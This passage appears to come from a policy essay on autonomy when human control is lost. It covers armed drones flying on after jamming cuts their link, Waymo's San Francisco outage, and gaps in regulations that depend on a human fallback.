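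Jamming can cut the radio link to an armed drone just before the drone reaches its target. The operator then cannot take over, so the human backup in the reliability formula is zero. A drone with its own guidance can keep following the target the operator chose.

If the jammer covers the last kilometre and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, it has to fly without its operator for about 33 seconds. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 330 metres in that time, so a drone that only flew to the last known position would probably miss. The drone therefore needs software that can recognise and follow the vehicle, but the software only has to do this one task for half a minute. A drone that searches for a new target for an hour after losing its link has far more autonomy in both time and scope, and many more chances to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

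The argument for autonomy is weaker for an attack drone than for a missile defence system or a car, which have to act because somebody may be hurt if they don't. A drone that loses its link can often break off and fly away or come down in an empty area. Its operator loses the attack and perhaps the drone, which may matter greatly in a war, but the drone does not need to finish the attack to be safe.

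The legal and moral objections apply however well the guidance works. An attack that was lawful when the operator chose the target may be unlawful 33 seconds later, if the soldiers have surrendered or a bus has pulled up beside them, but nobody can call the drone off. Better software might recognise some of these changes, and a commander could reduce the risk by allowing such attacks only where there are no civilians nearby. Some people would still object, because they believe a person must make each decision to kill and remain able to reverse it. Supporters can reply that an artillery crew cannot recall a shell either. That comparison is fairly strong if a person chose the target the drone is following, but much weaker if the drone chose it.

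### What regulators ask about time

California's regulator requires companies to report stops of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help, but this rule does not limit how long a car may block a road. After the power cut, the regulator asked Waymo how many stops there were and how long they lasted. Waymo disclosed the number, but its representatives would not tell the city how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

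Waymo told the commission that the San Francisco outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking should address. Independent experts disagree. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants rules on how companies use remote assistance, according to Aaj News' *Waymo's outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. Such a rule could require a company to disconnect its cars from remote assistants during a test and report how many cleared the road unaided and how long they took.

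Rules for machines with a human fallback have a similar gap. The handover rules in UN Regulation 157 do not specify how long a driver must be able to drive after taking over. EASA's guidance on departing without an autopilot comes closer, because it can lead to a limit on flight time. The American nuclear rule sets a duration for the plant but not for its staff. None of these rules requires operators to show that they can work without automation for a stated time, and neither does the American requirement for human control of weapons such as the Patriot.
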